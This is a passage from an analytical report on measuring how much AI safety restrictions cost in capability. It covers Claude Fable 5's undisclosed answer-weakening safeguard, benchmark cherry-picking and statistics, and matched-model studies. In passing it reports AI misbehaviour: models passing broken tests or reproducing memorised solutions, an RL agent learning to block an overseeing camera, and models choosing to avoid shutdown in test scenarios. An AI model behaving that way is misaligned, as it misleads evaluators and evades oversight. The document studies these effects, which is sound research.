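Fable 5 originally had another safeguard, which the launch post didn't mention. It applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models, such as designing specialised chips or the systems that train a model. Anthropic disclosed it in the original 319-page system card, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers to these requests less effective, by changing the prompt or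 adjusting the model itself. It would not tell the user or hand the request to another model.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share could be much larger for those organisations. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would weaken about 30% of the answers they received. The share would be lower if AI developers use Claude more heavily than other customers, which seems likely.

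These weakened answers are also a problem for Anthropic's launch claim that performance was effectively the same as Mythos 5's in sessions without a fallback. A session with a deliberately weakened answer had no fallback, so it would have counted as unaffected. At 0.03% of traffic, this hardly changes the average. But the affected customers had no way to find out, and a tester could not have removed such answers from a benchmark the way Vals AI removed fallbacks.

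Fortune (2026) reported a major backlash within hours of the release. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* incorrectly said that the restriction was missing from the model's documentation and that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. The system card had disclosed the restriction and ruled out rerouting. The critics' main complaint was still fair, because few customers read such a long document, and those who did could not tell which of their answers Anthropic had weakened.

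By 11 June Anthropic had reversed the policy. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company's apology, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Users would now see when a flagged request was sent to Opus 4.8, or be given a reason if it was refused. But Anthropic kept the restriction, and Willison wrote that it would have been much better to drop it entirely.

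Anthropic revised the system card the same day and listed the changes at the front. The new description of the safeguard says it should not affect the vast majority of AI development, but no longer gives the 0.03% estimate. Another section mentions that early prototypes of the hidden version caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. Anthropic mentions this as a concern about the model's welfare, but the failures also suggest that such a safeguard can do more damage than its designers intend.

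### The July return

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government issued an export control directive. In response, Anthropic shut off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. After talks with the administration, Mythos 5 returned to some American organisations on 27 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Customers went 19 days without Fable 5, a far greater loss than any fallback.

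Fable 5 returned with an additional cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, Mercor measured the effect by repeating tests from June. Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks that required finding faults using the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score for connecting software systems fell by only 2 points. A separate test of professional services work showed no meaningful change.

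Mercor's comparison is the clearest outside measurement in this case, because it used the same benchmarks before and after a known change to the safeguards. It measures only what the new classifier added, since the June version was already restricted. It also shows how quickly a figure can go out of date, since a programmer who relied on the launch post in July would have been reading about a less restrictive product.

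### Later models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later in July. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from The Batch's publisher, reports that Opus 5 falls back less often than Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests and never on biology or chemistry requests, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. Opus 5 scored 61 points on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 with fallback, so the less restricted model was now both the better and the cheaper choice for many customers.

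Fewer fallbacks do not necessarily mean that restrictions interfere less with harmless work. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. If this made the model worse at harmless security work, its answers would be weaker, but the number of fallbacks would not reflect that.

In August, Anthropic claimed to have reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. How much this helped biologists depends on the rate before the change. If nearly every biology request had triggered a fallback, as Vals AI's tests in June suggested, about 15% still would. That would be a large improvement, but biologists would still trigger the safeguard much more often than the average user did in June.

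Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with a restricted Fable 5.1 for the public and a Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on biology and cybersecurity tasks. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, measured refusal rates of 16.8% and 49.3% on the same biology benchmark, depending on which program passed the tasks to the model. The difference shows that refusal rates depend on the setup as well as the model. These rates don't disprove the August claim, because they concern a newer model and a different set of tasks.

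Artificial Analysis reported in September that fallback models had written about 4% of the output for Fable 5.1 on its index. Its June figure of 8% was a share of tasks, so the two are not directly comparable. A fallback model may write only the end of a long task, so the share of output can be lower even if the same share of tasks involves a fallback.

Vals AI had meanwhile begun publishing both kinds of score on its own page. Fable 5.1's overall result was 67.87% with fallback and 66.85% if assisted tasks count as failures. A customer can use the first to judge the service as a whole and the second to judge what Fable 5.1 does without help.

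### Did Anthropic play the cost down?

Anthropic had reasons to make the safeguards' drawbacks look small. It was launching an expensive product and had filed confidential papers for its share sale just over a week earlier. An average over all sessions was one of the most flattering figures it could have put in the launch post. The hidden safeguard also protected the company from competitors, although Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards, and later about foreign adversaries.

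Anthropic's other actions fit poorly with a plan to mislead. It admitted in the launch post that the safeguards were too strict, and it published Fable 5's loss on Terminal-Bench. It gave early access to Artificial Analysis, which reported a higher fallback rate on the same day. In July it warned programmers about the new classifier before they could discover the problem themselves. A company might do all this because it is honest, or because it knows users will notice refusals anyway.

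The hidden safeguard is harder to excuse, because Anthropic chose not to tell the people it affected. But Anthropic described the safeguard and estimated its reach in the public system card, which a company trying to keep the policy secret would be unlikely to do. Anthropic may have thought this disclosure was enough, or hoped that few people would read that far.

An average over sessions is also an ordinary figure to publish for a general audience. Publishing only the average would look more like selective reporting if Anthropic already had a separate fallback rate for biologists or security researchers by 9 June.

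## How far can the choice of benchmark and unit move the figure?

Anthropic's 5% was a share of sessions, while the outside testers counted benchmark tasks. A developer can make a restriction's effect look larger or smaller by changing what it counts or which tests it reports, without publishing a false number.

### Sessions, requests and users

Suppose a session contains 20 requests and a safety classifier flags each one independently with probability p. The chance that it flags at least one is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. If that chance is 5%, p is about 0.26%, so the developer could truthfully say that the classifier affects 5% of sessions or 0.26% of requests. It could also report the share of users affected in a month, which would be about 79% if each user had 30 such sessions.

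Real requests are not independent, because a virologist who asks one question about viruses will probably ask another. If the classifier flagged all 20 requests in every affected session, the request rate would also be 5%. With sessions of this length, a session rate of 5% is compatible with any request rate from 0.25% to 5%. Readers can't convert between the two rates unless the developer also publishes the length of sessions and how much the flagged requests cluster. Any of these rates can also fall because frustrated users have left.

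Developers can also choose how to report a drop in a benchmark score. If a restriction lowers a score from 90% to 88%, the developer can call this a loss of 2 percentage points or a 20% increase in errors, from 10% of answers to 12%.

### Choosing which results to publish

Benchmark results contain random error, so a developer that runs many tests can report only the luckiest results. Suppose it runs 20 benchmarks with and without a restriction. The true loss is 2 points on each, and each measured loss has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the five most favourable results will on average be about 3.6 points better than the truth. The developer could report only those five and claim an average gain of about 1.6 points.

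A developer arguing against a law could report the five worst results instead. The average loss across those five would be about 5.6 points, which overstates the true loss by the same 3.6 points. The average of all 20 results would usually be within about 1.3 points of the true loss. Even leaving out only the worse half of the results would turn the 2-point loss into a gain of about 0.3.

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. In 2025, eleven prominent developers highlighted 231 different ones across 139 model releases. But a missing score is not evidence that a model did badly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic give no scores for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500. The strongest models get nearly everything right on these tests, so customers would learn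 little from the scores. The paper adds that developers may also leave out a benchmark because it is expensive or for strategic reasons.

### Evidence that developers select scores

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) covers about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers found that some companies had privately tested many unreleased versions and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

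To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers acknowledge that several of them worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had complained to the site about its treatment.

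LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from chance differences. With margins of about 21 points either way, picking the higher of two identical entries would add about 6 points on average. The best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high, unless the site collected new votes before publishing the score.

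LMArena says the advantage shrinks because it keeps collecting votes. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested a much larger effect, but they give two sizes for it, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena also objects that the simulated gain depends on how different the researchers assumed the versions were, and this criticism is strong.

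The company said any developer could test privately under a policy it had published in March 2024. It promised to label some scores provisional until enough new votes came in. Willison was disappointed that its first response didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best result.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

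A wider search found little evidence of this kind of gaming. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models' estimated ability on nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported with their ability on ten that none of them had. The models looked slightly better on the reported benchmarks, by the equivalent of two or three months of normal progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks produced a gap at least that large about 22% of the time, so chance could easily explain it. But the study counted a benchmark as reported if any of eight developers had ever published a score on it, so it could not have detected one developer leaving out its own bad result on a benchmark that others report.

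These studies examine how capable models look, but the same method would work for understating the capability lost to restrictions. A developer might train ten equally good restricted versions of a model, each with an independent random error in its score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores would be about 3 points too high on average, so comparing it with the score of a single unrestricted version would hide a true loss of about 3 points.

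### What "no significant loss" means

A developer may wrongly conclude that a restriction causes no loss of capability because its test was too small to find a statistically significant one. Suppose the developer gives the restricted and unrestricted models different sets of 500 questions, and both get about 60% right. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and that of the difference is about 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the result, extends about 6 points on either side of the measured difference. If the restricted model were truly 3 points worse, the test would fail to find a significant loss about five times in six.

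Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for how many questions a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1 point, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each model in this example must answer

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.24) / 0.01² ≈ 37,600 questions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call the test's power. Each 0.24 is one model's variance, 0.6 × 0.4. Few benchmarks have close to that many questions, and halving the loss one wants to detect quadruples the number needed.

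A developer can make a finding of "no significant loss" more likely by running a smaller test, though it might also choose a small test to save money. The confidence interval is much more informative than the significance result. If the measured loss is 1 point and the interval runs from a 5-point gain to a 7-point loss, the true loss remains almost unknown, while an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points would show that it was small. A developer can claim that a restriction causes no meaningful loss only if the whole interval lies below an equivalence margin fixed in advance.

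Noise can also help a developer that wants to report a large performance loss. Even if a restriction had no effect on any of 20 independent benchmarks, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one showed a statistically significant loss.

Published margins of error may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. If they are half their proper size, a reported margin of 3 points should be 6. One common mistake is to treat related questions as independent. Miller found that correcting this mistake tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

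Many researchers report no margin of error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audits 227 papers that compared AI systems by having a language model judge their answers. Fewer than half of the papers eligible for the uncertainty check disclosed any, and the audit concludes that researchers report differences much smaller than their tests can detect. A language model also coded the papers for the audit, though it agreed with human spot checks about 88% of the time.

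### Testing both models on the same questions

A developer can make a test much more sensitive by giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one. If each model gets its own set, one may score lower simply because its questions were harder. With a shared set, hard questions count against both, and most of that effect cancels out. In Miller's notation, the variance of the difference is

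Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance, the last term, is larger when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. A restricted model and its unrestricted version should agree on most questions, so this method suits restriction costs particularly well.

Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that using the same questions for both models typically halves the variance of the difference in their scores. Much of the remaining variance arises because a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Testers can reduce this variance by asking each question many times and averaging the results.

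Wang studied two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. The random error from variation in the models' answers was about six times the error from the choice of questions. If that ratio held for a restricted and an unrestricted model that get 60% right, detecting a 1-point loss with 80% power would take the following numbers.

| Test design | Questions | Answers from each model |
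|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each model | 37,600 | 37,600 |
| Same questions, one answer each | 18,800 | 18,800 |
| Same questions, 36 answers each | About 1,000 | About 36,600 |

The last design requires a lot of computing but far fewer questions, and good questions are usually harder to get than computing power. Repetition helps less when the test is small. For 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that asking each question ten times instead of once would reduce the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. His example assumes that questions are spread evenly from those a model never answers correctly to those it always does. The detectable difference would be smaller for models that get nearly everything right, but GPQA Diamond would still be too small to measure a loss of 1 point reliably.

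To compare answers one by one, a tester needs both models' results on each question. Developers have these for their own models but often publish only average scores. An outsider with two averages must use the less sensitive calculation and may be unable to rule out chance as the explanation for a drop, even if the developer's records show a clear loss.

### Broken tasks and memorised answers

Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if the questions are flawed. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to fix real bugs in public software, then runs hidden tests on the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. One problem's hidden tests required a function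 name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some problems or their official solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions.

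OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Of the 731 tasks, investigators using AI agents judged 200 broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken overall. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

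The best models nevertheless scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark's tasks were sound, so these models must have passed some broken ones. Some tests were too lenient and accepted incomplete work. In other cases the models may have guessed what the tests required or remembered the solution.

Tasks that no model can pass make the capability lost to a restriction look smaller. If 30% of tasks are impossible and the restricted model does 10 points worse on the rest, its overall score falls by only 7 points. Memorised answers can have the same effect, because a model that has become worse at programming may still reproduce solutions it has memorised. But if the restriction filters the training data, it may also remove solutions that the model would otherwise have memorised. The score would then fall even if the model could program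 as well as before.

### Short tests and long tasks

A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, saturated benchmarks no longer strongly distinguish between models. A restriction could make a model considerably worse at difficult work without lowering its score on a saturated benchmark.

Short tests can also miss losses that build up over long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) analyses how a model's accuracy on single steps limits the length of the tasks it can finish. If every step must succeed and the chance of success is always p, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. A model that gets 99.5% of steps right will finish a 100-step task about 61% of the time. If a restriction lowers its accuracy per step to 99%, it will finish only about 37% of the time. A half-point loss on a test of single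 steps, far too small for most benchmarks to detect, becomes a 24-point loss on the 100-step task.

Real models are less regular than this, because their accuracy can change during a task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. Relying on short tests is still quite risky. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code to simulate three-dimensional scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on one type of task with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's programming tool Codex, so a developer could also change the measured loss by choosing the software around the model.

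Very hard tests have the opposite problem from saturated ones, because a model's score may already be too low for a restriction to reduce it much. On another type of task in *ExeWorldBench*, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero at 8 steps.

If a developer erases a model's memory between sessions, the model will do just as well as before on an exam in which every question stands alone. It may do much worse on a week-long project. The developer could honestly report no loss on the exam, but that result would be irrelevant to customers with long projects.

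Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to separate the effects of length. A tester measures how often a model succeeds at short stages that match those of the long task, then predicts how often it should finish the whole task. If a model succeeds at each of ten stages 95% of the time, it should finish about 60% of the tasks. If it finishes only 30%, something about doing the stages in sequence has made them harder. Peng and colleagues stress that this gap doesn't identify the cause. But if the gap were much larger for the model with restricted memory than for the unrestricted one, the memory limit would be the most likely explanation.

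### The same model on different tasks

The measured alignment tax also varies by task. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, report losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, with larger losses in safer models. Recent work has focused on models that reason in writing before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites findings that safety training can make such models worse at reasoning, and that safety examples with shorter reasoning can improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. The loss therefore depends on both how the developer trained the model and what the researcher tested.

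The definitions of the safety tax also cover different tasks. *SAVeR²* counts only reasoning, so a model that had become worse only at translation would have no safety tax by its definition. The same model would have one by the definition in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* if the general tests included translation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of the trade-off. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety training must make a model less useful.

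Differences between tasks can be large even within one profession, as Mercor found when it repeated its programming tests on Claude Fable 5 in July.

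## What does an undisclosed comparison model hide?

Suppose a developer restricts what its new model can do in biology, and the model scores 70 on a science benchmark. The previous release scored 65, so customers see a gain of 5 points. The developer also has a twin model, trained in the same way but without the restriction, that scores 76. The restriction therefore removed 6 points from what would have been an 11-point gain, but nobody who knows only the 70 and the 65 can work this out.

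A developer can truthfully say that performance rose if it wants the restriction to look harmless, or quote the 6 points if it wants to show legislators how much a safeguard lowers performance.

### The models a developer could choose

The previous release and the twin are only two of the possible comparison models. Suppose that, of the 6 points lost to restrictions, 4 come from filtering the training data, 1 from refusal training and 1 from a safety classifier. The table adds invented scores for the other comparison models. The base model is the model before it learns to follow instructions.

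| Comparison model | Its score | Apparent change in the restricted model | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | Gain of 20 | Mostly the benefit of learning to follow instructions |
| Same model with the classifier off | 71 | Loss of 1 | The classifier |
| Helpful-only model | 72 | Loss of 2 | The classifier and refusal training |
| Model trained identically on unfiltered data | 74 | Loss of 4 | The filtering |
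| Twin with none of the three restrictions | 76 | Loss of 6 | All three restrictions |
| Previous release | 65 | Gain of 5 | The restrictions combined with all other changes since |
| Competitor's model | 73 | Loss of 3 | Every difference between the two companies' models |

Comparing the new model with the previous release makes the result depend on the release schedule. If the developer had released an intermediate model that scored 69, the same restricted model would show a gain of 1 point instead of 5. Comparing it with a competitor's model helps customers choose between the two, but the competitor's model may be larger, newer or better at science for reasons unrelated to safety.

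In practice, the separate losses may not add up as they do in the table. A classifier might block questions that the filtered model could not have answered anyway. Turning the classifier off would then raise the filtered model's score by 1 point but an unfiltered model's score by perhaps 3. A developer that publishes the loss from one restriction therefore also needs to say which others were in place.

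### Restrictions with and without a switch

A developer can measure a classifier's effect by running the same benchmark with it on and off. Developers often already offer both versions. Anthropic (2026) expanded its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. The program now offers qualifying security professionals three tiers of access to Anthropic's most capable models with classifiers that block less. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a similar pair.

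Unlike a classifier, a filter on the training data can't be switched off in the finished model. The model never learned what the filter removed, so the developer can measure the loss only by going back to the point where the restriction began and training a second model without it. A developer that publishes no comparison for a training restriction may never have trained that second model, whereas one that publishes none for a classifier has probably either not run a fairly easy test or not released the result.

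### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after announcing that it would limit access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and test new cyber safeguards on weaker models first. In parentheses in the launch post, Anthropic mentioned that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities, meaning that it had tried to lower them more than the model's other abilities.

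Measuring whether this worked would require comparing the model with a twin on both cyberattacks and ordinary programming. For example, the restriction might lower the cyberattack score from 60 to 45 and the programming score from 80 to 78. The 15-point drop would be intended, but the 2-point drop would make the model less useful to programmers who never wanted to attack anything. Some loss in programming ability is plausible because finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as finding any other bug.

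The launch post gives no score for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without these efforts. It compares Opus 4.7 with the previous release, Opus 4.6, and with Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, especially on the hardest tasks, which appeals to customers. Its cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, which reassures people worried about cyberattacks.

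Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was more capable in general, so Opus 4.7 would probably have been worse than it at cyber tasks even without the restriction. The word "experimented" also leaves open how much the efforts changed the model that customers received.

Anthropic could have left the experiment out of the post, so the missing figure doesn't look like an attempt to conceal the restriction. But a reader still can't tell whether the restriction made the model 0, 2 or 10 points worse for ordinary programmers.

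### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic left cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training, as it had with Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the model still became much better at those tasks because it was more capable in general. It came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at turning them into working attacks.

The launch post compares Opus 5's cyber skills with those of Mythos 5. The summary in Anthropic's system card, which covers five cyber evaluations and outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, also compares them with Opus 4.8's. Neither includes a score for a version of Opus 5 trained on cyber tasks. Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 under the same restriction, so Opus 5's improvement over it doesn't show how much the restriction weakened those skills. Mythos 5's lead may come partly from other differences in how Anthropic built it.

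Anthropic has a helpful-only version of Opus 5, which the system card describes as having no safeguards. It would be a good comparison model for measuring the effects of refusal training and classifiers. But it comes from the same training process as the public version, so it presumably never practised cyber tasks either. Comparing the two would therefore not show how much this restriction reduced Opus 5's capabilities.

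It is also hard to choose the right comparison model. Undoing a data filter means putting back a known set of documents. For Opus 5, someone would have to decide how many cyber tasks the model would otherwise have been trained on, and a comparison model trained on more of them would make the capability loss from the restriction look larger. If Anthropic used the training time for ordinary programming tasks instead, Opus 5 may be better at those than the comparison model would have been. Outsiders can't resolve this because, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes, Anthropic has not disclosed the model's training data or methods.

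Anthropic also expected the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Like the reduction in biology fallbacks that it claimed in August, this figure compares two restricted products. A security engineer can learn little from it without knowing how often the classifiers on Fable 5 intervene.

### Matched models: filtering biology

Academic researchers sometimes train the comparison model themselves. *Deep Ignorance* compared several language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One was trained on unfiltered data, and the others on data filtered to remove material on biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage. Because less text remained, the filtered models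 were trained on some of it more than once to reach the same total.

The filtered models knew much less about biological threats. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of common sense, reading and the 53 subjects in MMLU furthest from the filtered material. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

This result gives biologists little reassurance because it covers subjects other than biology. The researchers tested ordinary school and college biology separately. Their models were also far weaker than commercial ones, worked only with text and had not been trained to act as assistants. The researchers warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks don't detect.

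Still, readers know exactly which models the researchers compared and can download them to repeat the tests. According to the paper, none of the leading developers that had mentioned filtering their training data by August 2025 had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result.

### Matched models: text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) later used the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* as the baseline in another experiment. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether training a model on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly makes it behave worse. They trained one version without most text about AI, removing about 9% of the documents in the main training stage. For other versions, they kept that text and added invented documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

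The researchers then gave the models scenarios with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as avoiding shutdown. On the main set of questions, the unfiltered model chose the harmful action 45% of the time, the filtered one 31% and the one with good examples 9%. The researchers measured all these rates before assistant training.

The researchers measured the alignment tax after assistant training, using seven tests of general ability. The table shows the averages and the results for the two tests with the largest losses, ARC Easy (school science questions) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning).

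| Version | Average of seven tests | ARC Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 49% | 85% | 66% |
| Filtered | 48% | 83% | 65% |
| Good examples throughout training | 45% | 74% | 55% |
| Good examples in roughly the last tenth of training | 47% | 83% | 58% |
| Good examples in a short extra stage at the end | 47% | 83% | 63% |

Tice and colleagues call the safety tax minimal, at 4 points at most. They seem to have rounded the averages before subtracting them, because the scores on the seven tests imply a largest average loss of about 4.6 points. The average also hides losses of 11 points on both ARC Easy and PIQA. Only the filtered version has a capability restriction in the strict sense, and it lost about 1.4 points on average.

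Even that small loss may be due to chance. The researchers could afford to train each version only once, so they don't know how much the scores would differ between two identical runs. The unfiltered baseline may also have had an advantage, because its main dataset had been tuned for several of these tests. Almost any change to the data might then lower the scores, even one unrelated to safety.

### Matched models: limiting long-term plans

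Some proposed restrictions limit how a system learns instead of what it reads. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested one of these in *MONA* (2025). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that lead to rewards, including rewards that arrive many steps later. It can therefore learn a long plan that earns rewards in a way its designers never intended. MONA trains the system using only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's judgement of whether the step is a good one for the future.

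The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three small settings. In two of them, language models did two-step tasks, such as writing tests for a program and then writing the program. In the third, an agent moved boxes around a simple grid over more steps. Its designers wanted it to push one box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it after that. The agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes for extra reward under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

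The MONA agent earned less reward but did what its designers wanted. A developer could therefore report the restriction as a loss by publishing the rewards, or as a gain by publishing how often the agent behaved as intended. Readers need to know what the developer measured as well as which model it used for comparison.

The experiments provide little evidence of how much capability commercial models, which can work on much longer tasks, would lose under MONA. MONA also relies on the overseer to recognise a promising step. If a good plan begins with a step the overseer doesn't understand, a system trained with MONA may never learn the plan, and ordinary training would then have a real advantage.

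### When outsiders build a substitute

Few outsiders can train a large model twice. But if a developer lets people download its model, they can alter a copy so that it rarely refuses requests and compare it with the original. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) did this in *Who Pays More for Safety?* to find out whether safety training disadvantages users more in some languages than in others.

The paper explains why it didn't use one of the more obvious comparison models. A base model often can't hold a coherent conversation. Developers keep their helpful-only models private and usually build them for testing attacks, so these models may still have had some safety training.

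Yoon and colleagues used four models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each original model and its altered copy harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. They translated the 300 English requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An OpenAI model judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers define the "safety cost" as the rate at which the altered copy wins, adjusted for ties and narrow wins.

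According to the abstract, people who use other languages "consistently" lose more than English speakers, but the results for individual models are more mixed. The table shows the altered copy's average win rate in the other five languages minus its win rate in English.

| Model | Difference from English, in percentage points | Same, for answers of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 | +13.3 |
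| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 | +8.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 | −5.9 |

The gap is clear for two of the four models, close to zero for one and reversed for the fourth, Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute the reversal to Qwen3's safeguards often failing to respond in other languages, which leaves people using those languages with less protection and so less to lose. Their own safety test only weakly supports this explanation. The original Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.67% of harmful requests in both English and Thai, and to 3.49% in Chinese.

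The study also found, more generally, that counting refusals misses part of the difference between the two versions. Even when both answered, the judge often preferred one, most commonly because it gave more usable or more complete information.

### What the substitute gets wrong

The term "safety cost" makes these results easy to misread. If the original and the copy are equally helpful, the copy should win about 50% of the time, so a safety cost of 50% means no loss of helpfulness. Gemma's copy won about 17.5% of the time in English and 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the original, restricted model, even in the languages where the reported safety cost was higher.

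Safety training may have made Gemma more helpful, or altering the copy may have damaged it. Some evidence suggests damage. On ordinary tests in English, the copies scored 0.6 to 2.5 points lower than the originals, and Gemma's copy scored 4.8 points lower in Chinese. A caption in the paper describes these differences as a performance drop caused by safety training, but the safety-trained originals scored higher. Comparing a restricted model with a damaged copy understates how much the restriction reduced performance.

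The method is better suited to comparing languages, because damage that affects every language equally cancels out. Yoon and colleagues checked this with 300 ordinary requests that don't sound dangerous. With these requests, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how the models handle requests that sound dangerous, though about a third of Gemma's gap may have another cause.

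They also trained a matched pair of small models from the base version of Qwen3 8B. Both were trained on the same 60,000 instruction-following examples. One was then trained on 20,000 more ordinary examples, and the other on 20,000 safety examples in English. The model without safety training won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages. The altered copy of the larger Qwen3 had won 57.4% and 47.9%, so the measured loss in performance was greater in English with both methods.

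The matched pair and the altered copy differed on Chinese, with rates of 41.5% and 55.6% respectively. The researchers think Qwen3's developer gave Chinese more attention in safety training than they did. They left out Korean because their small models wrote it so badly. The check supports the reversed gap for Qwen3, but the researchers didn't repeat the check for Gemma or Qwen2.5, the two models behind the paper's main conclusion.

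Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can apply this method to Claude or GPT, because it requires a copy of the model itself.

### Reasons for keeping the unrestricted model private

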